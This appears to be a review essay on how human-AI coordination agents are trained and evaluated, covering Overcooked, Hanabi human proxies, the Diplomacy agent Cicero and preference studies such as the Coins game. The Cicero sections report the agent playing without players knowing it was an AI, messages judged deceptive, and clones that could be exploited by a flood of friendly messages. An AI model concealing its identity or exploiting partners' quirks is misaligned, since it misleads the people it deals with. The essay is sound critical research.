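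In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), each of the 130 participants compared the researchers' own agent with one other, assigned at random. This design keeps sessions short and still lets people compare agents directly, but only a fraction of the participants test each rival agent. The researchers' agent is also in every comparison, so a participant who guesses which one it is could favour it throughout.

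### Whether human data are unnecessary

The 2021 result shows that a developer can train a good Overcooked partner without data from human games. Such data could still be useful, since the agent that used it was trained with a much more limited set of partners.

Strouse and colleagues recorded five human games of 1,200 steps in each kitchen, or 6,000 steps, a third of the roughly 18,000 that Carroll and colleagues had. (Strouse and colleagues report 12,000, which would be two thirds. They may have counted each player's steps separately, but then Carroll and colleagues' figure should double too.) Half of the data trained the proxy used for testing, so the clone that the agent practised with learned from the equivalent of two and a half games per kitchen.

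The shortage may not have mattered much, since the researchers found that their clones performed about as well as the 2019 ones. A bigger problem is that one agent practised with a single partner made from human data, while the other practised with 96 partners made without it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of human data from the effect of having more partners. A fair comparison would match the 96 artificial partners against a large and varied set of human-like ones. Strouse and colleagues partly recognise this, mentioning evidence from games between agents that practising with several clones makes an agent more robust, and suggesting that the idea be tested with people.

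The researchers also used human data to develop the agent, though not to train it. They compared pools of 4 to 128 agents by how well the resulting agent did with the human proxy, and chose a pool of 32. They used the same kind of test to decide which agents to try with people, and then ran the final evaluation with 114 people. The paper's title is accurate about the training data, but a developer with no human data couldn't have followed the same procedure.

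The method replaces human games in training with an enormous amount of simulated play. Each agent trained for a billion steps, which is over six years of continuous cooking at five steps per second, the speed of the human test. The method needs 33 such runs. All 25 human games would take 100 minutes at the same speed. This trade is a good one in Overcooked because a computer can simulate a kitchen exactly and very fast, but it is much less attractive for a task where the person is the hard part to simulate.

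Strouse and colleagues also concede that their method requires a known, fixed reward and may produce poor partners if that reward doesn't match how people approach the task. Suppose a parent is cooking with a child and wants the child to carry the soup to the table. An agent that earns points for each delivery will learn to carry the soup itself whenever it is closer than the child. Practising with 96 partners won't correct this, because they all trained for the same points. Someone has to find out that the reward is wrong by observing people or asking them.

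The average over the pool can also hide failures, because an agent may raise it by improving with most partners while getting worse with a few. Li and colleagues call this cooperative incompatibility. Their method repeatedly adds a new agent to the pool and gives more weight in training to the partners that the current agents handle badly. This helps only with the kinds of partner in the pool. If no self-play run produces a cook who behaves like a certain group of people, reweighting can't prepare an agent to work with that group.

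The generative model of Liang and colleagues, known as GAMMA, offers a better way to settle the dispute, because it can learn from human or simulated games. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, describe how such a model works. One network, the encoder, reads a recorded game and turns it into a range of plausible values for z, the numbers that encode a player's style. A second network, the decoder, uses z and the player's history to predict the next action. Training maximises

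(average of Σ log p(action | z, history)) − β × KL(encoder's range for z ‖ standard normal distribution).

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second, weighted by β, penalizes the encoder's values for deviating from a standard normal distribution, since the styles might otherwise be scattered with large gaps between them. The developer can then draw a new z from the normal distribution and expect the decoder to play in a reasonably coherent style, even if nobody in the records played quite that way.

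A developer with only a few human games could therefore add them to a large stock of simulated ones. This would be particularly useful if simulated games cover the basic mechanics of cooking and human games are mainly needed for the habits that self-play doesn't produce. How few human games would be enough is an open question, but Liang and colleagues' good results with human data suggest that the 2021 comparison underestimated what such data can contribute.

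### What the newer studies can show

Later studies have mostly kept the within-participant design. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference that each study could detect with 80% power, in standard deviations of people's scores. The values for the within-participant studies use ρ = 0.5, which is a guess.

| Study | People | Games per person | Kitchens | Main measures | Smallest detectable difference |
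| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | Five of 1 minute, all with one agent | Five | Score | 0.9 |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | 20 of 1 minute, with several agents | Five | Score, preference | 0.26 |
| *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* | 40 | 1-minute games with several agents | Five | Score, collisions, rated fluency | 0.45 |
| Yang and colleagues | 66 | Three of 2 minutes, one per agent | Burrito kitchen | Score, ratings, ranking | 0.35 |
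| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Six of 200 steps, one per agent | Two, one per person | Score, ratings | 0.33 |

The samples are large enough for the reported effects. In the study by Yang and colleagues, people averaged 476 points with the new agent and 356 with GAMMA. Based on the published standard errors, this difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, twice what a sample of 66 people can reliably detect. Of the 66, 48 ranked the new agent first. The researchers hid the agents' names, randomised their order, and used paired statistical tests, which compare results from the same person. Zhang and colleagues used an unpaired test for the scores, which raises their smallest detectable difference from 0.33 to about 0.47 standard deviations.

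Neither study provides much evidence on whether human training data help, because every agent in them learned from simulated games. This includes the version of GAMMA that Yang and colleagues tested, whose partner model they trained on 1,728 games between artificial agents. Both studies compare ways of producing artificial variety and leave out the clone-trained agent, the main rival in 2021.

Zhang and colleagues still create their practice partners the way Fictitious Co-Play did, with six agents at early, middle and late stages of training. They also train the new agent to predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's move. Its internal state then carries information about the partner's skill, and it adapts its behaviour to match. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent puts its onion in the nearest pot if its partner is fully trained,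 because that partner can be expected to bring another. With a barely trained partner, it tends to walk to a pot that already holds two onions, so that at least one soup gets cooked. When it played with people, its estimate of their skill loosely followed how much experience of the game they reported.

The participants are a narrow group. Zhang and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, and their median age was 28.5, although the oldest was 72. Yang and colleagues don't state where they found their participants, how old they were or which of the game's four kitchens they played in. A comparison between agents can still hold despite an unusual sample if the same agent would be better for everybody. But the better agent is less likely to be the same for people who have never played a video game, since an agent tuned to quick players may leave them with nothing to do.

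More measures don't always give a fuller picture either. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* presents a method that penalises practice partners for approaching certain situations, so that they have to find other ways to cook. In its human test, the resulting agent had the fewest collisions per delivery. But a team that delivers more gets a better figure even if it collides just as often, so the measure partly repeats the score. Collisions per minute would separate collisions from the score. In the burrito game, the score includes tips that grow when players deliver orders in sequence, although the tutorial told participants they could deliver in any sequence. An agent that happened to follow the sequence could gain points for something its human partner had no reason to care about.

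The newer designs have the advantage of sampling agents as well as people. Two training runs of the same method can produce a good partner and a bad one, so Zhang and colleagues trained each agent eight times and drew one of the eight at random for every game. The state-blocking study used five runs. The results therefore reflect the training methods and not just one lucky run.

Kitchens are the weakest part of the sample. A study with two kitchens can show that an agent is better in those two, but adding participants can't show that it is better in a third. Yang and colleagues point out that all five original kitchens contain only onions and allow only one recipe, so players always know what a partner is trying to cook. The difficulty is almost entirely in working out who goes where. Their burrito game has several ingredients and hides everything outside a small window around each player,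 which makes it a harder test of whether an agent can work out what its partner is doing.

Simulated people can't fill these gaps, because they are built from the same small set of recorded games. Zhang and colleagues built their human proxies from 30% of the 2019 games, which came to five games for each of four kitchens and three for Forced Coordination.

A direct test of the value of human data would be fairly cheap by comparison. Researchers could train the same partner generator twice, once on simulated games alone and once with some human games added, then train an agent with each and have people play with both agents. They would need about 34 people to detect a difference of half a standard deviation if ρ is 0.5. They would also need several training runs of each agent, and kitchens that appeared in neither the human games nor the agents' training.

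## Hanabi and Diplomacy: learning from archives of online games

Every human game used in the Overcooked studies came from paid participants, so the datasets were small. Hanabi and Diplomacy players have left much larger records on websites where they play for fun. One Hanabi archive holds more than a thousand times as many games as the 2019 Overcooked dataset. But nobody designed these archives as studies, so researchers can't control who plays, what the players know about each other, or which games are missing.

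### A hundred thousand games of Hanabi

In Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards, a team builds five stacks, one for each colour, each running from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every card of that kind in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight tokens, and a discard restores one. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three lives. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25, but a team that loses all its lives scores 0. There are too few tokens to describe every card, so experienced players rely on conventions.

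In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built a public test from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live. They released 3,079 games for others to train on and made human proxies from the full archive. Entrants preregister an experiment and get a single run of 1,000 games with the proxies, which stay on the organisers' server. These restrictions make it hard to tune an agent to the proxies' quirks. An optional second test measures how well the agent predicts human moves in games the organisers withheld.

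The proxies began as behaviour clones with a memory of the game so far. These clones often failed when they played with copies of themselves, losing all their lives in 11 to 18% of two-player games and 66 to 76% of three-player games. As in Overcooked, the clones played badly in positions that were rare in the records.

The archive may have contributed to this. The average two-player score is 23.09, and the lowest in over 100,000 games is 1. Even good players must lose all three lives now and then, so the most likely explanation is that lost games are missing from the dataset. If so, the clones had few examples of how people play when a game is going badly. The dataset does include abandoned games, since the shortest two-player game lasted two moves.

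### Staying close to human play

Dizdarević and colleagues improved the clones by training them further through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone's behavior. Without the penalty, the agents drifted from the clones' conventions, and some played worse than the clones did, even when paired with copies of themselves.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give the idea a precise form. Let τ(a) be the probability that the clone gives to action a, and u(a) the expected value of that action. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

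Σ π(a) u(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The first sum is the expected value. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from τ, which is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as π gives more probability to actions that people rarely take. λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play.

To find the best π, set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Then u(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every action, which gives

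π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but A is worth 1 and B is worth 2. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 × e ≈ 2.45 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the agent plays A with probability 0.77 and B with probability 0.23. It plays the better move more often than people do, but still mostly plays like a person. With λ = 0.2, the weights are about 134 and 2,203, so it plays A with probability 0.06 and B with probability 0.94. It plays both moves equally often when λ = 1/ln 9, or about 0.46.

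Under this formula, gaps in an archive also carry over to the agent. If τ(a) is zero, the agent never chooses a, however good it is. A rare action can still be chosen if it is good enough, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of its rarity.

Jacob and colleagues found that, in chess and Go, adding search to a clone of human play can make it both stronger and better at predicting human moves. A chess clone trained on roughly 10 million games by players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Adding a search that looked ahead but stayed close to the clone raised the figure to 54.3%. Some search settings beat the plain clone in over 90% of games and still predicted people better. Strong players presumably think ahead, and a clone without search misses some of that. When the search gave too little weight to the clone, accuracy fell to 52.4%.

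In Hanabi, the extra training did cost some accuracy. Dizdarević and colleagues trained a series of agents that differed only in λ. With no penalty at all, the agent never scored 0 in 5,000 games with its own copy, but it predicted only 33% of human moves, compared with 67% for the clone it started from. At λ = 0.13, the agent had the best average score with its own copy, 23.42, and predicted 61%. (They measure the divergence in the opposite direction and scale λ differently, so these values aren't comparable with those in the example.)

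### How human the proxies are

The finished proxies predicted 63% of people's moves in the two-player game and about 44% in the three-player game, slightly fewer than the clones did. A proxy chooses among roughly 20 moves with two players and 30 with three, so both rates are far better than guessing. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player proxies scored about as well as the people in the archive, and the three-player proxies scored about two points lower.

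A more convincing check paired the proxies with the original clones. One three-player clone averaged 7.2 points with copies of itself but 18.9 with two proxies. An agent trained from the same clone without the penalty averaged 4.0 with its copies and 6.9 with the proxies. The proxies had evidently kept the clones' conventions. They also gave hints about as often as people did and knew a similar amount about the cards they played, but quite different strategies could produce the same two averages.

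None of these checks involved a person. They compare the proxies with the archive, so they can't detect anything the archive lacks. Dizdarević and colleagues agree that the ultimate validation is to have people play with the proxies.

The proxies may also represent only one community of players, since every game in the archive follows the H-Group conventions, a system taught within that community. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the conventions are a collection of techniques rather than a single strategy, and that players mix and adapt them according to their skill, so the archive still contains a variety of styles.

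Although players combine the techniques differently, they share a system for interpreting hints that someone who has just learned Hanabi from the rulebook doesn't know. A high score with the proxies is therefore good evidence that an agent can play with this community, but weak evidence that it can play with people outside it, such as a family. Collecting more games from the same website wouldn't solve this, because they would come from the same kind of player.

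There may also be fewer players than the number of games suggests, as there were in the Hanabi archive that Fukushima and Puphal used. Because Dizdarević and colleagues held out games rather than players, the same person can appear in both the training and the test data. The proxies might predict a newcomer less well, even one who had studied the conventions.

### Scores on the challenge

The table shows the first agents' average scores with the proxies. The last column gives the average of −log π(a | s) for the human moves in two-player games, so lower is better.

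| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players | Prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | Not tested | 1.33 |
| Trained with a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 | 7.81 |
| Clone with further regularised training | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 | 0.96 |
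| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 | Not tested |
| Clone | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 | 0.86 |

The plain clone predicted people's moves best but was the worst partner. It lost all its lives in most games, and a game lost that way scores 0 however well it began. The agent that had trained with a clone was one of the worst at predicting people's moves but scored 19.41 in two-player games. It may have settled on one good move where people might make any of several, which produces a huge prediction error whenever a person chooses a different one. As with the Overcooked clones, accuracy on recorded moves is a poor guide to how well an agent plays.

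Off-belief learning, which trains an agent to play well without relying on arbitrary conventions, won the two-player test without using human games. Fictitious Co-Play, which worked well in Overcooked, did much worse, although Dizdarević and colleagues trained it only once because it needs so much computing. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games, so its narrow lead with three players means little. Newer language models may do much better.

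The number of human games also mattered. In two-player games, an agent scored 22.59 when its practice partner was a clone of the whole archive, compared with 19.41 when the clone came from the released games. The higher score also beats off-belief learning, so human data did help once there were about a hundred thousand games instead of a thousand or so. The comparison somewhat favors this agent, because its practice partner and the proxies in the test came from the same records.

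### Self-play in Diplomacy

Unlike Hanabi, which is a common-payoff game, Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who gets 18 wins outright. Units of equal strength block each other, so players need support from other players' units to make progress. They negotiate in private, then all submit orders at the same time, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises.

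*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play alone to play Diplomacy without messages. DORA was superhuman in the two-player version, which is zero-sum. In the seven-player game, one DORA agent playing with six agents built from human data did no better than average, and one agent built from human data playing with six DORA agents lost badly. The second result would be hard to explain by weakness in DORA alone. Each kind of agent apparently had its own norms, perhaps about whom to support and when to turn on a leader, and an agent that didn't share the group's norms did worse. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) likewise concludes that DORA plays poorly with agents other than itself.

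Messages make the problem worse, since agents that learn to talk only with each other tend to invent a language nobody else understands. A larger and more varied pool of practice partners, which solved much of the problem in Overcooked, is unlikely to help. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, argue that no pool can be varied enough to cover language, because any word could stand for anything. Self-play alone would not teach an agent that "I'll support you into Belgium" is an offer of help.

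### How Cicero used its archive

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) presented Cicero, an agent built at Meta that negotiates in ordinary English. They obtained 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included messages, 12.9 million in all. The website removed names and other personal information before sharing the games.

A clone trained on these games predicts each player's orders from the board and the conversation, and serves as τ in the formula. Cicero uses the formula to predict what the others will do, then chooses the action that maximises u(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.003. Since u is Cicero's expected share of the final score, the penalty for an order that people give once in a thousand times is 0.003 × ln 1000, or about two percentage points. Cicero uses a larger λ when predicting the other players, which keeps its predictions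 of them closer to human play than its own choices.

A language model then writes messages that fit the plan. To train it, the researchers needed to know what the writer of each archived message was planning, which the archive doesn't record. It contains the orders players finally gave, but players lie and change their minds. So Bakhtin and colleagues trained another model on exchanges that seemed truthful and used it to label every message with a likely plan. On a small test set, the labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time.

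The archive also mixes strong players with weak ones. Carroll and colleagues discarded low-scoring games, but the Cicero team kept everything and gave the language model each writer's rating on a scale from 1 to 5. During play, they set the rating to 5 so that the model imitated roughly the top fifth of players. This seems better than discarding games when there is enough data, since a model can learn the language even from weak players' games.

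Even at this scale, the clone confused cause and effect. In one position, it gave a 94% probability that England would move an army to Norway. Brown and colleagues then added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to go to Belgium, though England had agreed to nothing. This led the clone to give an 85% probability to a move to Belgium. People in the archive rarely thank each other for agreements that were never made, so thanks reliably predict a move without causing it. A person would be unlikely to make this mistake, and Cicero mostly avoided it because its planning also accounts for whether a move benefits the player making it.

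The same weakness makes clones unreliable for testing a negotiator. In simulated games against six clones, Cicero scored 32.0%. A version that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4%, and a version whose messages weren't based on a plan did at least as well as the original. People in the archive write more friendly messages to players they are cooperating with, and the clones had learned to respond to friendly messages with friendly moves, almost regardless of content. An agent could exploit a similar quirk in the Hanabi proxies without anyone noticing. Keeping the proxies on a server makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

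Some of the archive's faults carried over into Cicero's messages to real players. Of the pronouns that Brown and colleagues searched for in the archived messages, 75% were masculine and 1% were feminine, and Cicero tended to call other players "he".

### Forty anonymous games

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation rounds. Its 82 opponents didn't know they were playing with an AI. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, more than double its opponents' 12.4% (Bakhtin et al.).

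That comparison makes the margin look bigger than it is. The seven shares in each game add up to 100%, so every point Cicero wins also lowers its opponents' average. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3%, and Cicero got 1.8 times that.

Forty games is also a small sample for such an unpredictable game. Over 280 simulated games, the standard error of Cicero's score was 1.7 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points per game. If scores in the league games varied as much, the standard error over 40 games would be about 4.5 points. Cicero would then almost certainly be better than the average opponent, but its true average score could be anywhere from about 17% to 35%.

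Cicero's rank is similarly uncertain. Bakhtin and colleagues place it in the top 10% of players with more than one game, and by the published scores it came fourth of 46. Many of the others had played only two or three games, so their positions depended heavily on luck. Among the 19 players with at least five games, Cicero came second, behind someone who averaged 35% over 11 games.

A player can win at Diplomacy through good tactics, so a high score doesn't show that Cicero cooperated well. Brown and colleagues counted how often Cicero and another player successfully combined a move with support for it. Cicero did this 2.6 times per game, compared with 3.5 times for the human players. Cicero's figure would have been 2.1 with the orders it had planned before any talking, so negotiation helped it coordinate.

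### Tactics or persuasion

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested Cicero's negotiating more directly. In each of 24 games, two to four people played with copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and told them beforehand that a computer was taking part. Before each round of talks, the players entered the orders they planned to give. They also marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or false.

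Cicero won 20 of the games, which Wongkamjan and colleagues take as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. But copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so the copies would have won about 14 games between them if all players had been equally good. Twenty wins is still clearly more than that, but it is less impressive than 20 wins by a single copy playing against six people.

The planned orders made it possible to measure persuasion. A suggestion counted as successful if it appeared in the other player's final orders but not in the orders that player had planned before the talks. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1% of the time, and Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded 10.9% of the time.

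In a separate experiment, the researchers had seven copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games, with three of the seven sending messages. Copies that sent sensible messages about moves gained only 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages from old games, a difference chance could easily explain. Playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 supply centres. This suggests Cicero's strength is mostly tactical, though a copy of Cicero may be harder to influence than a person. In the simulations by Brown and colleagues, talking more had almost no effect on other copies either.

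The gap in persuasion is harder to interpret, because the players knew there were machines in the game. They could recognise Cicero fairly well, and got better at it as a game went on. They judged 14.4% of its messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet a program that compared messages with moves found that people broke their commitments to each other about twice as often as Cicero broke its commitments to them. Only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, so this is rough evidence. Cicero's suggestions may have failed partly because they were poor and partly because players distrusted a machine, and the study can't separate the two.

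### Whether to tell the players

Cicero's designers kept its identity secret because they wanted to find out whether it could pass as a person and feared that players who knew about it would treat it differently. This fear had some basis in earlier experiments without messages, where several players said they had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it.

In their own games, Wongkamjan and colleagues found signs that people treated Cicero differently from human players. They report that lies to Cicero made up 3.7% of people's messages and lies to other people 0.6%, about a sixfold difference. But both percentages are shares of all the messages people sent, and most of those went to Cicero. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of player, the rates are about 5.3% and 2.0%, so people still lied more often to Cicero, but by a factor of less than three.

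The two studies can't show how much the announcement itself changed people's behaviour, because they also differed in the players, the length of the negotiations and the number of machines in each game. To measure its effect, researchers could announce the AI in a random half of otherwise identical games.

Which test is more useful depends on whether people will know they are dealing with an AI when the system is in use. A secret test measures how well an agent negotiates with people who think it is human. Most people who deal with an office assistant or a shopping agent will know it is an AI, so an open test is more relevant for such systems because it includes the effect of any distrust.

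Secrecy also kept Cicero's opponents from refusing to spend two hours bargaining with a program. The website told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but Brown and colleagues told the players about Cicero only after the experiments had ended, when they also asked permission to publish the players' exchanges with it. They could have announced at the start of the season that an AI would enter some games, without saying which, and let players opt out. Some players would have tried to identify it, but with one machine among dozens of anonymous players, many of their guesses would have been wrong.

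## The coin game: measuring which partner people prefer

The people who negotiated with Cicero never had to say whether they would want to play with it again. Developers usually need to know this, because people can switch off an assistant they dislike, even if it improves the team's results. People's preferences in the Fictitious Co-Play study showed that developers can't learn this from the team's score. In a mixed-motive task, a team score can also hide that one player did well at the other's expense.

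Psychologists have found that people quickly judge strangers on warmth (whether the stranger means well) and competence (whether the stranger can achieve their goals). McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, tested whether these two judgements predict which artificial partners people prefer, and whether including them predicts preference better than the score alone does.

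### A game with something to steal

In the game Coins, two players of different colours walk around a small room for one minute. Coins in both colours appear at random, and a player collects one by stepping on it. Each coin earns the player who collects it 1 point, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Each player gains in the short run by taking every coin within reach, though the pair does best if both leave each other's coins alone. Two equally quick players who grab everything earn nothing on average, because half the coins each one takes make the other lose 2 points.

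McKee and colleagues used self-play to train selfish and prosocial agents. An angle θ set how much an agent valued each player's reward:

U = r_self · cos θ + r_other · sin θ.

At θ = 0°, only the agent's own reward counts, so a coin in the other player's colour is worth 1. At θ = 45°, both rewards count equally, and the same coin is worth 0.71 × (1 − 2) = −0.71. The selfish agents learned to take every coin, while the prosocial agents learned to avoid the other player's coins. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half its moves with random ones. They expected people to rate the prosocial agents as warmer and the clumsy ones as less competent, so they could check whether the ratings reflected these built-in differences.

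### Twelve games without a scoreboard

The 101 participants in Study 1, recruited through Prolific, each played 12 games. Their partners were four agents, presented in pairs. Each participant played with all six possible pairs in random order, and so met each agent three times, always in the same colour. After every game, participants rated on five-point scales how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" their partner was. After every second game, they said which of the last two partners they preferred. Each point was worth 10 cents, so a stolen coin cost its owner 20 cents.

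The screen showed the last three coins collected but no running totals. Participants therefore had to judge a partner by what it did rather than by a displayed total, which makes the ratings more informative. It also makes the score less able to predict preferences, because people knew their scores only roughly when they stated which partner they preferred.

Study 2 repeated the experiment with 99 people and no losses, in case people had reacted unusually strongly to losing points. Every reward went up by 2, so a coin in a player's own colour gave that player 3 and the partner 2, while a coin in the partner's colour gave 3 and 0. McKee and colleagues say that this preserves the dilemma, but that isn't quite right, because players receive the extra points only when someone collects a coin. If nobody else would have collected a coin in the partner's colour, taking it lowered the pair's total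 by 1 under the original rewards but raises it by 3 under the new ones. With the new rewards, taking the coin hurts the partner only if the partner would otherwise have collected it.

### Whether impressions add to the score

People's ratings reflected the differences built into the agents. In Study 1, the prosocial agents averaged 2.52 for warmth and the selfish ones 0.75, on a scale that apparently ran from 0 to 4. The steady agents averaged 2.53 for competence and the clumsy ones 2.00. People preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones. Between the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one to the steady one.

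To find out whether impressions add to the score, the researchers put both into one model. In simplified form, the probability p of preferring partner A to partner B is given by

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × (difference in warmth) + b₂ × (difference in competence) + b₃ × (difference in the participant's score).

If warmth mattered only because warm partners let people score more, b₁ would be near zero once the score was in the model. The table shows how much the odds of preferring a partner multiply when a predictor rises by one standard deviation, so a value of 2 turns even odds into two to one. Study 3 used a different measure of preference, so its values aren't directly comparable with the others.

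| Study | People | Measure of preference | Warmth | Score | Competence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 101 | Rating of one partner against another | 3.02 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 99 | The same, without losses | 5.56 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 301 | Choice to play again or alone | 2.27 | 1.47 | Not significant |

Perceived warmth predicted preference beyond the score in all three studies, though the score also mattered. The agents differed much more in perceived warmth than in perceived competence, which made it easier for warmth to predict preference. If the four agents had been equally friendly but very different in skill, competence might have been the stronger predictor.

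The values below 1 for competence surprised the researchers. The game probably explains them, since a skilful selfish partner steals more coins than a clumsy one. In a common-payoff game, people would have less reason to prefer a clumsy partner.

A more serious concern is that the same people gave both the ratings and the preferences, moments apart. Someone may call a partner cold because they dislike it, which would make the warmth rating partly a second measure of preference. Designing the agents to differ in how prosocial they were doesn't settle this, because the prosocial agents also left people more coins.

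A newer experiment varied warmth directly. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleśkiewicz (2026) had 400 US residents play a trust game, in which a person decides how much money to hand to a partner who might not return any. People trusted AI partners less than human ones, especially when the partners were low in warmth.

### Asking people and letting them choose

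It costs nothing to tell a researcher that one liked a partner, so stated preferences are vulnerable to demand effects. In Study 3, participants had to act on their preference. Each of the 301 participants played one game with one agent, rated it, and then chose whether to play another paid game with it or alone. Among people who would otherwise have been evenly split, an extra point of warmth raised the chance of staying with the partner from 50% to about 68%. Competence made no detectable difference. (The main text says that it remained significant once the score was included, but the appendix gives p = .44.)

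McKee and colleagues conclude that stated preferences correspond closely to real choices. Their evidence is that warmth predicts both, but no participant in these studies both stated a preference and made a real choice. Study 3 also used a between-participant design, with one game per person instead of 12, and compared having a partner with having none. Under its rules, each coin a partner collected could earn the participant 2 points, so some people may have kept a partner they disliked to earn more money. A direct test would ask people which of two partners they prefer, then let them pick one for a paid game.

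Even so, a choice like this is worth adding to most studies. It takes one extra question and one extra game, and it resembles people's decision to keep using a product or drop it. But each person gives only a yes or a no, so the study needs many participants.

### Hanabi partners with similar scores

The coin game can't fully separate liking a partner from benefiting from it. An earlier Hanabi experiment came closer, because its two partners led to similar scores. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared an agent trained with other-play, the method meant to avoid arbitrary conventions, with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. Each of 29 people played three games with each agent, in counterbalanced order and without knowing which was which. They rated 12 statements after every game and compared the two partners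 directly at the end.

The scores didn't differ significantly (p = .71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They also trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Three participants reached 24 of the 25 possible points in a game with the learned agent. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with the learned agent and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference rating. One participant complained about the learned agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

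With 29 people, the study could reliably detect only score differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it doesn't show that the two partners were equally good. The preference result also depends on the mix of players, because the nineteen who considered themselves experienced rated the learned agent much lower than the ten novices did. Both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experienced players rely on conventions, as the archive of online Hanabi games also shows, so they had more reason to be annoyed by a partner that ignored those conventions.

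*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents with 241 people, and the earlier finding about learned agents no longer held. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, and SmartBot and the other-play agent got comparable ratings. The researchers say this largely supports their earlier result, but in 2021 people had clearly preferred SmartBot. Perhaps the new sample contained fewer experts.

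The data do support a weak link between score and liking. Across all eight agents, the correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the teamwork was 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 when an agent that moved at random was excluded. Noise in the two measures explains part of this weakness. An observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(reliability of the score × reliability of the rating). If the reliabilities were 0.5 and 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a true one of about 0.32, which is still modest.

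Participants in the 2025 experiment could also press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed the agent playing a card, 43% were for cards that the information already given showed to be unplayable. This is more useful to a developer than a low trust rating because it identifies the moves to fix.

### Leaving people some of the work

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a partner that helps too readily. A person and an agent shared a circular field and collected points by intercepting moving targets before the targets left the field. The person clicked on a target and the program steered, so the skill was in choosing targets. The 287 participants each played with two of five agents, first with one limit on the number of targets (5 or 15) and then with the other. After each pair of rounds, they chose the partner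 they preferred. The table shows how often people chose each agent over the alternative.

| Agent | How it behaves | Up to 5 targets | Up to 15 targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorant | Plans its best route and ignores the person | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Avoids targets the person is about to intercept | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Also stays in the other half of the field | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but waits as long as the person does between moves | 50% | 54% |
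| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The Ignorant agent collected the most points, but people scored worst alongside it. Neither the person's score nor the agent's had a noteworthy effect on which partner people chose. People tended to reject partners whose scores were far from their own, especially partners who were ahead. When there were few targets, they also rejected partners who took the ones they were aiming for. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people want to contribute meaningfully. That fits the data, but an equal score isn't enough to make people prefer a partner, because they chose the Delay agent, which was designed to match their pace, only about half the time.

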